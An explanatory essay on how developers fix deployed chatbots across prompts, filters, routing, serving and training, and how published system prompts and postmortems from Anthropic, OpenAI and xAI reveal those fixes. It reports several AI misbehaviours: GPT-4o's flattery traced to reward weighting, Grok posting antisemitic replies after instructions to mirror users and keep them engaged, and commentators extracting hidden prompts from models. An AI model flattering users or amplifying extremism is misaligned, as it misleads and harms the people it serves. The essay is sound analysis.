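# Published system prompts, release notes and postmortems as records of AI model fixes

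## What can be changed to fix a deployed model, and what each change leaves visible

A deployed AI model is one that people already use, whether through a chat app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send text to the model and get text back. People using the model often run into faults that testing missed. For example, it may flatter them, give wrong medical advice, overuse a phrase or lose track of a task halfway through. The developer can then edit the model's instructions, filter its inputs or outputs, train it again, go back to an older version or repair the software that runs it.

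Outsiders seldom see developers fix a deployed model, and they learn about fixes mainly from documents that developers publish: system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), release notes (dated notices of a change to a model or product) and postmortems (a developer's account of what went wrong, why, and what it changed). How much an outsider can learn depends largely on which layer of a chat product the developer changed, because a change to one layer may be obvious to every customer while a change to another is not visible anywhere.

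### How a reply comes about

When someone asks a chat app whether to take a tablet with food, the app sends the model much more than that question. The system prompt comes first and covers matters such as tone, the company's current products and subjects that need care. In some products, including OpenAI's programming tool Codex, it is called the developer prompt. The app may also inject blocks of text during the conversation, such as descriptions of the tools the model can use or a reminder of a rule. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its apps since August 2024, and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has done so since May 2025. Updates to Anthropic's app prompts "do not apply to the Claude API", according to its *System prompts*, and API customers write their own.

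The assembled text then reaches the model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. From the weights and the text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Serving software, the code that runs the model on the developer's machines, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Claude's software keeps the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. After "take the tablet with", a model might give "water" a probability of 0.80 and "food" 0.15, with the rest spread over thousands of other words, most of which the software discards.

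A model picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers even when nobody has changed anything. This step can also go wrong while the weights stay the same, which makes it a serving fault. In August 2025, one such fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some of Claude's English replies. It affected only one of the three kinds of chip Anthropic runs Claude on, so customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were not affected.

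A filter is a separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a simple rule that blocks, replaces or flags a question or a reply without changing the model. It can act before the reply starts or partway through. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that, from the Claude 4 models on, classifiers can cut off a reply while it is still streaming to the customer. ChatGPT users may notice only a slower reply, or a notice in place of the content, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. API customers see more detail. OpenAI's *Safety checks* lists delayed streams, requests that stop without producing any text, errors and warning emails. OpenAI also uses a separate error code, cyber_policy, for requests that its cybersecurity filter stops. On Anthropic's API, a filtered request returns an ordinary response marked "refusal",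 usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

A refusal that comes from the model's training carries the same "refusal" marker as one from a filter. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* directs customers to the category field to see which classifier blocked them, but that field is empty when a refusal fits no named category, so the customer has to guess what caused the refusal.

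Many products also have a router, which sends a request to a different model from the one the user chose or expects. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the safety document published with GPT-5 in August 2025, describes a router that chooses a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the mix of models behind the app could change without anyone editing a rule. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, API customers got GPT-5's reasoning model directly, without a router, and ChatGPT's non-reasoning model had a separate name. Routing can also be a safety fix. By October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI was sending conversations that showed acute distress to particular models, and ChatGPT would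 tell users which model was active if they asked.

Product settings are the last layer. The important one is reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium to cut waiting times, and users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. They could have raised the setting themselves, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the control easier to find, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. To users, the lower default therefore looked much like a worse model.

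### How training changes the weights

Retraining means any change to the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, it shows the model ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and adjusts the weights so that the model produces similar ones. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using reward signals. It then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each reward signal measures a quality such as correctness, safety or whether users like the response.

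The weighting of the signals matters as much as the signals themselves. In a simple invented scheme, total reward = *a* × correctness + *b* × user approval. A blunt, accurate response scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering, sloppier one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, the blunt response earns more reward, 0.80 to 0.66. With both weights at 0.5, the flattering one earns more, 0.75 to 0.65, so training now pushes the model toward flattery although neither signal has changed. Learned behavior can also spread beyond the setting in which the developer rewarded it, particularly if the developer reuses the model's own responses as fine-tuning examples.

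### Speed, reach and traces

The table compares the layers. Entries without a date or duration are general judgements about how such systems work.

| Layer | How fast | Where it takes effect | Undoing it | Trace for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Slow: OpenAI shipped five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year | App and API, though API customers may have to ask for a new model name | Rollback, meaning a return to the earlier version: about 24 hours for GPT-4o in April 2025 | A new name on the API; in the app, a release note if the developer writes one |
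| Prompt (system prompt and injected blocks) | Hours: OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night, before the GPT-4o rollback began on the Monday | Only the product that carries the prompt | Delete the line: Anthropic took one out of Claude Code after four days | A diff (a line-by-line comparison of two versions) where the developer publishes the text; otherwise nothing |
| Filter | Fast for a rule or threshold, slower for a new classifier, which needs training of its own | App, API or both, as the developer chooses | Loosen it or switch it off; the model underneath has not changed | A delay or missing answer in the app; a refusal marker, category or error code on the API |
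| Routing | Fast for a rule, gradual where the developer keeps training the router | Mainly the app; on Anthropic's API, customers opt in to a fallback model | Change the rule back | On Anthropic's API, the name of the model that answered; in ChatGPT, a reply to a user who asks |
| Serving software | The search for the cause takes longest: Anthropic's stray characters lasted from 25 August to 2 September 2025 | App and API, sometimes on one kind of chip only | Put the earlier code back | A status-page entry or a postmortem; the model's name stays the same |
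| Product settings | Fast | The app or tool; API customers set their own value | Reset the default: Anthropic did so after 34 days | A control or notice in the product, sometimes a release note |

The quickest fixes tend to be the hardest to see. Editing an unpublished prompt takes hours and doesn't change the model's name or documentation. Releasing new weights takes far longer and, at least on Anthropic's API, is hard to miss. Anthropic has committed not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, so each ID refers to one fixed version, called a snapshot, and any newer version gets a new ID. For example, when the company launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, its *Claude Platform release notes* listed the model under its own ID. Customers would have to test the same ID repeatedly to catch a breach of Anthropic's commitment. Some older models also have short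 aliases that point to the most recent dated snapshot, so software that uses an alias could receive new weights without any change to its code.

OpenAI has been less strict about changing a model's name when it updates the model. On 28 May 2026, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API but kept the product name. OpenAI said answers would be easier to read and less often bullet-heavy, but did not say whether the changes came from training or a prompt.

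Serving faults leave the least regular record because nobody intends the change, so nobody writes a note about it. In September 2025, users could follow *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's status page, but Anthropic opened it weeks after the first complaints.

### One wrong answer and three repairs

These traces look different to different people. Suppose a chatbot tells people who take warfarin, a blood thinner, that ibuprofen is a safe painkiller for them. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A pharmacist complains, and the developer has to act.

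The easiest fix is to add a line to the app's system prompt telling the model never to recommend ibuprofen to someone on a blood thinner and to send them to a pharmacist or doctor. The app's users get a safe answer the same day, with no sign that anything has changed. An API customer, such as a company that runs a symptom checker on the same model, has its own system prompt and so keeps getting the wrong answer. The release notes may well have no entry for the fix. If the developer publishes its prompts, though, a diff shows the exact wording of the fix and its approximate date.

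Suppose the developer instead adds a filter that blocks any reply naming both drugs. The app user waits a little longer, then sees a message that the app cannot show the content. A nurse who asks why the pair is dangerous gets the same message, because the filter blocks warnings as well as recommendations. If the filter covers the API, the customer there gets a refusal marker or an error code, and can log it, count it and work out roughly which wording triggers it. The release notes might list a new filter category but nothing under the model's own name. The model's weights are unchanged, so a user who asks about the drugs by brand names that the filter does not cover still gets the bad advice.

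Retraining takes the longest. The developer writes sound answers about blood thinners and painkillers for supervised fine-tuning, or adds a reward signal for drug safety, and ships the result weeks or months later. The app user gets a correct answer, along with any other changes the training caused. The API customer sees a new model name, but the symptom checker keeps recommending ibuprofen as long as the customer's software calls the old model. The release notes include an entry for the new model, where the developer may claim better health answers without mentioning warfarin.

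Nobody can tell from the app alone whether a line in the system prompt or retraining fixed a wrong answer, because the answer changes the same way in both cases. API customers have a better chance, since they can send the same question to each model name without the app's prompt and compare the answers.

### Why the layer matters

"We have fixed it" can be true of the app but not the API. This matters for people who use a model through another company's product, such as the symptom checker, because they may never learn which one they depend on.

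A prompt line also leaves the underlying tendency in place. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes models that kept bringing up goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a habit OpenAI traced to a reward signal. OpenAI found the cause only after it had begun training GPT-5.5, so it added a hotfix to Codex, a short prompt instruction that suppresses a fault until the developer can retrain the model. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free". This suggests OpenAI expected the habit to return without the instruction, but it gave no count of how often that happens.

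Prompt lines can also do harm. To curb long-winded answers, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more. A later test that removed prompt lines one at a time linked this change to a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had also used training and product design to reduce verbosity, so the fix had no single layer, and an outsider who noticed shorter answers could not have told how much each change contributed.

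Readers can judge any published record of a fix by whether the developer names the fault, whether it names the layer it changed, and whether outsiders can check the account by comparing published texts, reading API responses, running tests or bringing in an investigator.

On 6 June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was rolling back a snapshot of its o4-mini model, less than a week old, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This short notice shows which layer changed, since OpenAI put earlier weights back into service. It only partly explains the fault, because OpenAI did not state what kind of content had set off the flags, and the monitoring runs inside the company.

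## Anthropic's published system prompts

Published system prompts have much the same strength and weakness as OpenAI's o4-mini notice. Any difference between two versions is by definition a prompt edit, but Anthropic rarely states what the edit was meant to fix, so readers have to infer it.

Anthropic opened its archive of system prompts in August 2024 with those for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison (2024) reports in *Anthropic Release Notes* that all three were dated 12 July 2024 and that Anthropic promised to add later changes. Much of what outsiders know about the archive comes from comparisons by Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about it since it opened.

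The archive covers the Claude apps for the web, desktop and phone. It leaves out the API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork (an assistant for office work), so it did not record the word limits that Anthropic put into Claude Code to shorten its answers. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) regrets that the archive omits Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

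At first Anthropic kept every prompt on a single page. By 2 September 2026 it had split the archive into an index and one page per model, with dated entries on each. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, has the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026. Anthropic revised the prompt for Claude Opus 4 twice without releasing a new model. It publishes the pages in several languages but leaves the prompts in English. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian page for that model, has entries for 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The last entry adds Fable 5.2, launched the same day, to the list of products Claude can tell people about.

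### How readers compare versions

Most programmers track changes to their files with Git, which stores each version as a dated "commit" and can show the differences between any two. Anthropic doesn't publish its prompts this way, so Willison (2026) built a Git history of them in April. He had Claude Code split Anthropic's page into one file per model and commit each version, backdated to match Anthropic's entry. Ordinary Git commands can then list a prompt's versions, compare them, or find the version in which a line first appeared.

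In September Willison replaced this with a better version, a public repository called claude-system-prompts. An automated job runs daily, and GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, writes a short summary of each change. He chose Luna partly because it is cheap, but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarize its own prompts, which might bias the summaries.

The repository has two kinds of file, which support different conclusions. A family file shows how the prompt changed from one model to the next, such as from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Anthropic changed the weights at the same time, so either change could explain a difference in the app's behavior. A single-model file shows how the prompt changed for one model. If Anthropic keeps its commitment not to change the weights behind a model's name, and the app runs those weights, then retraining did not cause a change in behavior between two dates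 in that file.

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic added rules on children's over-the-counter medicines to Opus 5's system prompt. Claude must now ask for the child's age and weight if it has neither, look up the product's label, and report the dose printed there. If it can't search the web or find the label, it must not give a number from memory. This is close to the invented warfarin case, except that anyone can read the rule. Parents using the app in November had a safeguard that was missing in August, although the model was the same.

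Anthropic sometimes puts the same line into several prompts at once. On 19 November 2025 it told Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that Claude "can insist on kindness and dignity" from people who insult it. Willison (2025) found the same words in the prompt for Opus 4.5. Because the line went to three models, it looks more like a policy on how Claude should behave than a fix for one model's quirk.

The dates need some care because they are the ones Anthropic puts on its entries. In the Opus 5 entry of 9 November 2026, after the US midterm elections on 3 November, Anthropic added a passage on helping people decide how to vote. Claude may match candidates to the priorities a person describes, but may not fill out the ballot. The entry does not show whether Anthropic put the passage into the app before the vote and published it late, or wrote it with later elections in mind.

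### The hotfix-then-retrain inference

When Anthropic removes a line from a system prompt, the fault that line addressed may remain. The change from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 in May 2025 is the best test of this so far, because two people compared the prompts and also checked the new model's behavior.

The Claude 3.7 prompt, from February 2025, contained instructions against two well-known failures. Language models are bad at counting letters because they read text as tokens, so Anthropic told Claude to number each letter before answering. Models also tend to give the standard answer to a famous riddle even when the riddle has been changed. Anthropic told Claude to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering, to check that it wasn't a new variant. Neither instruction was in the Claude 4 prompt.

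Drew Breunig, who writes about AI products, had already guessed that such lines were hotfixes. In *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities* (Breunig, 2025), he took their disappearance as confirmation. On his account, Anthropic notices a fault, suppresses it with a line in the prompt, trains it out of the next model and then deletes the line. He asked Claude 4 how many Rs there are in "strawberry", a question models used to get wrong, and it answered correctly. He concluded that retraining had "almost certainly" fixed the old faults, and he extended this conclusion to another deleted line, which had warned Claude against "hackneyed imagery" in its poems.

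Willison (2025) ran a more informative check in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, asking Claude Sonnet 4 the strawberry question once in the app and once through the API. Claude answered correctly both times. The API result matters more because the API doesn't use the app's prompt, so the correct answer could not have come from a counting instruction that Anthropic had moved to an unpublished part of that prompt.

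Willison then tried a modified riddle. In the original, a father and son are in a crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Willison used a version by the prompt writer Riley Goodside in which the surgeon is "emphatically male" and "also the boy's father", which leaves nothing to solve. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the boy must have two fathers, both in the app and through the API. Willison put the old puzzle instruction back, but Claude still failed until he had prodded it several more times.

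So the inference fails for riddles. Anthropic deleted the instruction while the fault was still there. The instruction no longer helped, which may be why Anthropic removed it, since even a useless line takes up space in every conversation.

The letter-counting result supports Breunig's theory only weakly. Neither man reported running Claude 3.7 without its counting instruction, so these checks can't show that the new weights count better than the old ones. "Strawberry" is also a poor test word, because people have written about it so often that a model could have learned the answer without getting better at counting.

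There are also too few trials. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, it gives *n* correct answers in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that is right only half the time would produce the three correct answers from Breunig and Willison one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). To rule out an error rate of 5% or more with the usual 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 correct answers in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. Running that many trials by hand in the app would be tedious, but a few lines of code could do it through the API.

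### Other reasons for deleting a line

A deletion proves that Anthropic removed an instruction from the published prompt. Retraining is one possible reason, and the archive contains some good evidence for other reasons.

Some lines are dropped from the prompt because a newer model's training data already covers the facts they supplied. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, stated that Donald Trump was president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. According to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Claude would otherwise deny that Trump was president, because its training data stopped too early and it had learned from that data that his claim to have won the 2020 election was false. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April with a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 (the date after which Claude cannot answer reliably), and its prompt no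 longer included the line.

This inference is much safer than the one about counting, because the new cutoff is in the same prompt as the deletion. A later case is similar. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. The Opus 5 prompt has a notice about the suspension, in which Anthropic explains that the events came after Claude's training data ended. Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, while Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026 and no such notice in its prompt. In both cases new weights replaced a line of the prompt by supplying a fact. This differs from removing a habit, which takes training aimed at that habit, because any new model gets new facts from its training data.

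Even the cutoff date in a system prompt is an instruction, so it may not show exactly where the training data ends. Anthropic told Claude 4 that its reliable knowledge ended in January 2025, but Willison found that the company's table of models listed March 2025. He suspected that Anthropic deliberately chose the earlier date to keep Claude from answering confidently about weeks its training data only partly covered.

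Anthropic may also delete lines because newer models work better with fewer of them. It has cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, told the outlet that models of the Fable 5 generation "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to hold them back. If so, a deleted example may never have concerned a fault. Anthropic has cut its app prompts far less. By Copes's count in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, the published prompt more than doubled in length between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7, then shrank by about 12% by Opus 5.

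Anthropic's ban on three words is the clearest warning that a deleted instruction may not mean the behavior was fixed. In the Opus 4.6 prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to say "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". The line was missing from the Opus 4.7 prompt two months later, and Willison, reasonably applying Breunig's theory, supposed that the new model "no longer misbehaves in the same way". But the ban was back in the first Opus 5 prompt, on 24 July 2026, and in the Fable 5.1 prompt on 1 September, now with the explanation that such words "come off as disingenuous".

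In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared Fable 5.1 only with Fable 5, whose prompt did not have the line, and called the line a good example of a hotfix. He thought the habit was either hard to train out or had been reported too late. He also advised readers to watch whether the line survived into the next generation of models, but it had already been removed and restored once. Opus 4.7 may have lost the habit and later training brought it back, or the habit may never have gone away and users kept complaining. In October Anthropic added "honest caveat" to a separate list of phrases for Opus 5 to avoid, so the problem had evidently persisted after three months of the ban.

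### Additions, and guesses at motives

A line added to a system prompt is stronger evidence that a model had a fault than a deleted line is that the fault was fixed. Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which make a visitor wonder what somebody did to make them necessary. An added line doesn't show which model had the fault or when, and commentators on the archive often supply those details themselves.

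Near the end of the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic told Claude never to begin a reply by calling a question or idea good, great, fascinating or profound. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering version of GPT-4o about a month earlier. Breunig wrote that this episode "clearly" inspired the line, and that Anthropic put the instruction in the prompt because the episode had come too late for it to train Claude against flattery.

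The timing fits this reading, but Anthropic had already banned openings such as "Absolutely!", "Great!" and especially "Certainly" in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt of July 2024, nine months before OpenAI's trouble. Willison quoted that prompt when the archive opened. OpenAI's experience may have led Anthropic to extend the ban to compliments, but Anthropic was already concerned about gushing openings. The Claude 4 line no longer appears in the prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. By Breunig's reasoning, training would have made the line unnecessary, but the history of "genuinely" is a reason to test that before believing it.

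The song-lyrics section of the Fable 5.1 prompt raises the same difficulty. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026), the German edition of that model's page, contains a long passage that forbids Claude to reproduce lyrics, poems or extracts from books, in whole or in part. The ban covers melodies written out note by note and lines that a user pastes in one at a time, but exempts lyrics and poems first published before 1929. A second passage applies the same rule to pictures Claude draws with code, including logos and cartoon characters. Anthropic gave no reason for adding either passage.

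Willison doubted it was a coincidence that the section appeared within days of news that two music publishers, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, were suing Anthropic over the use of song lyrics in training. He guessed that the rules on pictures were added because Fable had become good enough at drawing with code for the problem to matter.

The ban on lyrics is older than the lawsuit, though the suit may well have played a part. In May 2025 Willison went through an extracted copy of the full Claude 4 prompt, including parts that Anthropic didn't publish. In the instructions for web search, Anthropic told Claude never to quote lyrics "in ANY form" and gave "legal compliance" as one purpose of its copyright rules. In one worked example, Claude declines to put a verse of "Let It Go" on a child's party page. Fifteen months later Anthropic added a broader version of the rule to the published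 part of the prompt. The Opus 5 entries of 30 October and 9 November have no lyrics section, although people reach Opus 5 through the same apps. If Anthropic were reacting purely to the lawsuit, it would presumably want both models to refuse, but Opus 5 may get a similar instruction outside the published text.

The Fable 5.1 passage did at least let readers check that the published text was in use. It included an example in which a user requests a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude should decline to draw Sonic and offer a "comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" instead. Willison typed the same request into Claude and was offered the same axolotl in nearly the same words, which strongly suggests that the example was in the model's prompt.

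Breunig's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 contains more guesses of this kind. He worked from leaked copies of the full prompts, so some of the edits he discusses never appeared in Anthropic's archive.

| Edit in Fable 5.1 | In the published prompt? | Breunig's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Looser rule against bullet points, with a reason added: formatting feels formal in friendly chats | Yes | The old rule was partly to blame for dense, clipped prose |
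| Removed: rules against encouraging people to rely on Claude or keep talking to it | Yes | Conversations ended too abruptly, or people used Claude less |
| Added: Claude does not tell anyone that self-harm helps them | Yes | Safety training clashes with training to please the user |
| Longer definition of the financial details Claude should treat as sensitive | No | People ask about money often enough to cause incidents |
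| Replaced: suggested numbers of searches, now "as many tool calls as needed" | No | Newer models may have followed the numbers too literally |

The second row shows that a deletion reveals little about motive. Breunig offers a considerate reason and a commercial one, and either would produce the same diff. He said he would love to see the data behind the decision. Elsewhere in the archive, the same rules are missing from the Opus 5 prompt of July 2026, so Anthropic's reason probably wasn't specific to Fable 5.1. Anthropic also kept a line telling Claude to respect a user's wish to end the conversation, which does not suggest that it had given up the aim altogether.

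His explanation of the bullet-point rule is easier to test. He describes the style of Fable 5 and Opus 5 as lists written out without the bullets, and partly blames the system prompt. Anyone could ask Fable 5 the same questions through the API, without that prompt, and see whether the style persists.

Anthropic has confirmed the reason for one group of additions. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model for approved organizations, it reported that responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that parts of child safety had room for improvement. It wrote that updates to the app's system prompt had "largely dealt with" these problems. This is firmer evidence than anything a commentator can infer from a diff, because Anthropic identified both the problem and where it made the fix. Because the fix was in the app's prompt,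 it did not reach companies using Fable 5 through the API. Nearly three months later, Fable 5.1 received another line on self-harm, the one in the table, so Anthropic was evidently still using the prompt for part of this work.

### What Anthropic leaves out

The published prompt is only part of the text Claude receives. Breunig estimated that the complete Claude 4 prompt was about 23,000 tokens long, more than 11% of the model's context window. Willison counted 6,471 tokens in the instructions for the search tool alone. Anthropic published neither these instructions nor its descriptions of the other tools.

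Some of the missing instructions govern behavior that users readily notice. Breunig found in the leaked text that Anthropic had told Claude 3.7 to answer from its own knowledge and offer to search if that might help, but told Claude 4 to search immediately when a topic was time-sensitive. A reader with only the archive would have found no edit that explained the change and might have attributed it to the new weights.

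Anthropic also adds text in the middle of conversations. The Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 prompts list six reminders that Anthropic may send "when a classifier fires or another condition is met", including cyber_warning, ethics_reminder and ip_reminder. According to Anthropic, the long_conversation_reminder helps Claude keep to its instructions in a long chat and goes at the end of the user's message. Anthropic has not published the wording of the reminders or the conditions that trigger them. The reminders add an instruction instead of blocking the reply as an ordinary filter would, so a user would see only that Claude had become more careful. If "ip" stands for intellectual property, the ip_reminder could be how Anthropic instructs Opus 5 to refuse requests for lyrics, although nothing Anthropic has published confirms this.

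An instruction can also disappear from the archive while remaining in force. The Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, using a tool called end_conversation. The Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention the tool and instead has a passage that tells Claude to stay steady and keep its self-respect when someone is rude. The repository's automatic summary described this passage as "replacing the prior warning-and-end-conversation procedure", and any careful reader of the diff would have concluded the same.

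Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool anyway. It said it would try to redirect an abusive user several times, then give a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continued. It would also end a chat if the user asked it to and then confirmed. When he asked where these rules came from, it replied that they were in a separate block after the core prompt, alongside blocks for memory, past chats, web search and file creation. If that is right, Anthropic moved the procedure out of public view and made the model slower to end abusive chats, but the archive shows only that the procedure was deleted.

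This account may be unreliable because it comes from the model. Language models invent plausible details, especially about themselves, and Willison himself has called asking them such questions "mostly a bad idea". Asking a model to copy out its prompt is somewhat safer than asking it to explain its rules, because the prompt is in its context. Willison did this in April 2026 and got a list of 23 tools with their descriptions. The best way to check such a copy is to repeat the request with different wording and in fresh conversations, since invented text tends to vary between attempts. Willison trusted the prompt he extracted from ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025 because several approaches produced the same text, but for the end_conversation rules he published only one conversation.

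Anthropic's pages confirm parts of the account. The Fable 5 prompt named the tool, so the tool existed, and the list of reminders shows that Anthropic adds text outside the core prompt. The pages don't confirm Fable 5.1's wording of the rules, or that the rules were in a separate block.

In May 2025 Willison publicly asked Anthropic to publish its tool prompts, and he repeated the complaint about missing text in April and September 2026. The closest thing to a reply is a short addition to the archive's index page. On 27 October 2026 the page still described the system prompt as if each model had only one. By 29 November Anthropic had added that, for current models, it publishes "one version of the core system prompt", which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Anthropic didn't explain why or say how much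 the versions differ. A user with web search on may therefore still be getting an instruction that the archive shows as deleted, or may never have received one that it shows as added.

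## xAI's system prompts on GitHub

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts in the form that Willison had to build for himself from Anthropic's pages. It keeps them in a Git repository, grok-prompts, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so a reader should be able to look up what xAI was telling Grok on any given evening. In July 2025, however, when Grok praised Hitler on X, Elon Musk's social network, xAI blamed an instruction that Willison could not find anywhere in the repository's history.

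### How the repository began

In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI had no repository then, but it let users see the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that an employee who had joined from OpenAI made the change, and that xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he told critics, according to Fortune (2025).

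Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. In tests in April, Grok still did not name Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further fine-tuning (*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). Another possible cause is search, because Grok's answers can shift with what it finds on the web and X. When someone asked xAI to be more open about its other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

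On 14 May somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, which replies to people who tag it. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. xAI called the change unauthorized and restored the earlier prompt. It promised to publish all its system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change, and to stop employees from editing them without review.

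xAI had already restored the old prompt when it opened the repository, so there was no diff of the change that had caused the trouble. The Decoder printed a copy of the rogue instructions, which it got from Grok itself. The repository's first real test came seven weeks later.

### The July 2025 test

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI also added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. By Tuesday 8 July, the bot was posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off its replies, and that evening deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt.

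Anyone who read only the commits would have concluded that a prompt line caused the trouble, since xAI had added it just before and removed it just after. On 10 July, Willison (2025) gave the two new lines as his "best guess" at the root of the problem.

Late on Friday 11 July, xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. xAI said that an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the text reaches the model, had added a block of deprecated instructions, which xAI had stopped using. The language model itself had not changed. xAI said it had run "multiple ablations", experiments that remove one piece at a time to see which matters, and had traced the behavior to three lines. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone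 of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post's author engaged. xAI said that together these lines made the bot repeat whatever extremism it found in a thread.

The table sets the two records side by side. Times are Pacific.

| Date in July 2025 | Published prompts | xAI's account | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 6 | xAI adds the lines on biased media and politically incorrect claims | xAI does not blame these lines | A general move to the right in Grok's political answers |
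| Monday 7, about 11 pm | No sign of a change | A code update adds the deprecated instructions | The extremist replies on X |
| Tuesday 8, about 3 pm | No sign of a change | xAI disables the bot, 16 hours after the update | Why the replies stopped |
| Tuesday 8, evening | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line | xAI deletes the appended instructions, on a date it does not give | The published deletion looks like the repair, but xAI blamed other text |
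| Friday 11 | No sign of the blamed line in the history | xAI quotes the three lines and promises to publish the bot's new prompt | Why readers of the repository had picked the wrong lines |

On 12 July Willison added a note to his post saying that xAI had blamed a different set of instructions, which were not in the prompts on GitHub. He had read the diff correctly, but it didn't include those instructions.

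Some evidence supports xAI's account. The Sunday lines had been public for about a day before the code update, and the worst replies came after it. xAI also evidently did not regard the permission to be politically incorrect as the main danger. That permission was still in Grok 4's prompt on 11 July, and xAI kept it in the rewritten prompts but asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder reports in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

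The missing text may also have an innocent explanation. xAI's statement listed the whole appended block, which included the phrase "extremely skeptical" as a description of Grok. The prompts xAI released in May contained the same phrase, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The block may therefore have been an older prompt, related to a published one, that xAI retired before it opened the repository. If so, xAI had not been hiding a prompt in daily use. But nobody outside xAI could review this change, even though xAI had promised that the public could review every change.

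xAI's statement also left out figures from its experiments, such as how often the bot posted hate speech with and without each line. xAI didn't say whether the Sunday lines were in the prompt during those experiments, so they may have made the deprecated ones more harmful. Musk had offered a third explanation on 9 July, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which puts more of the fault in the model.

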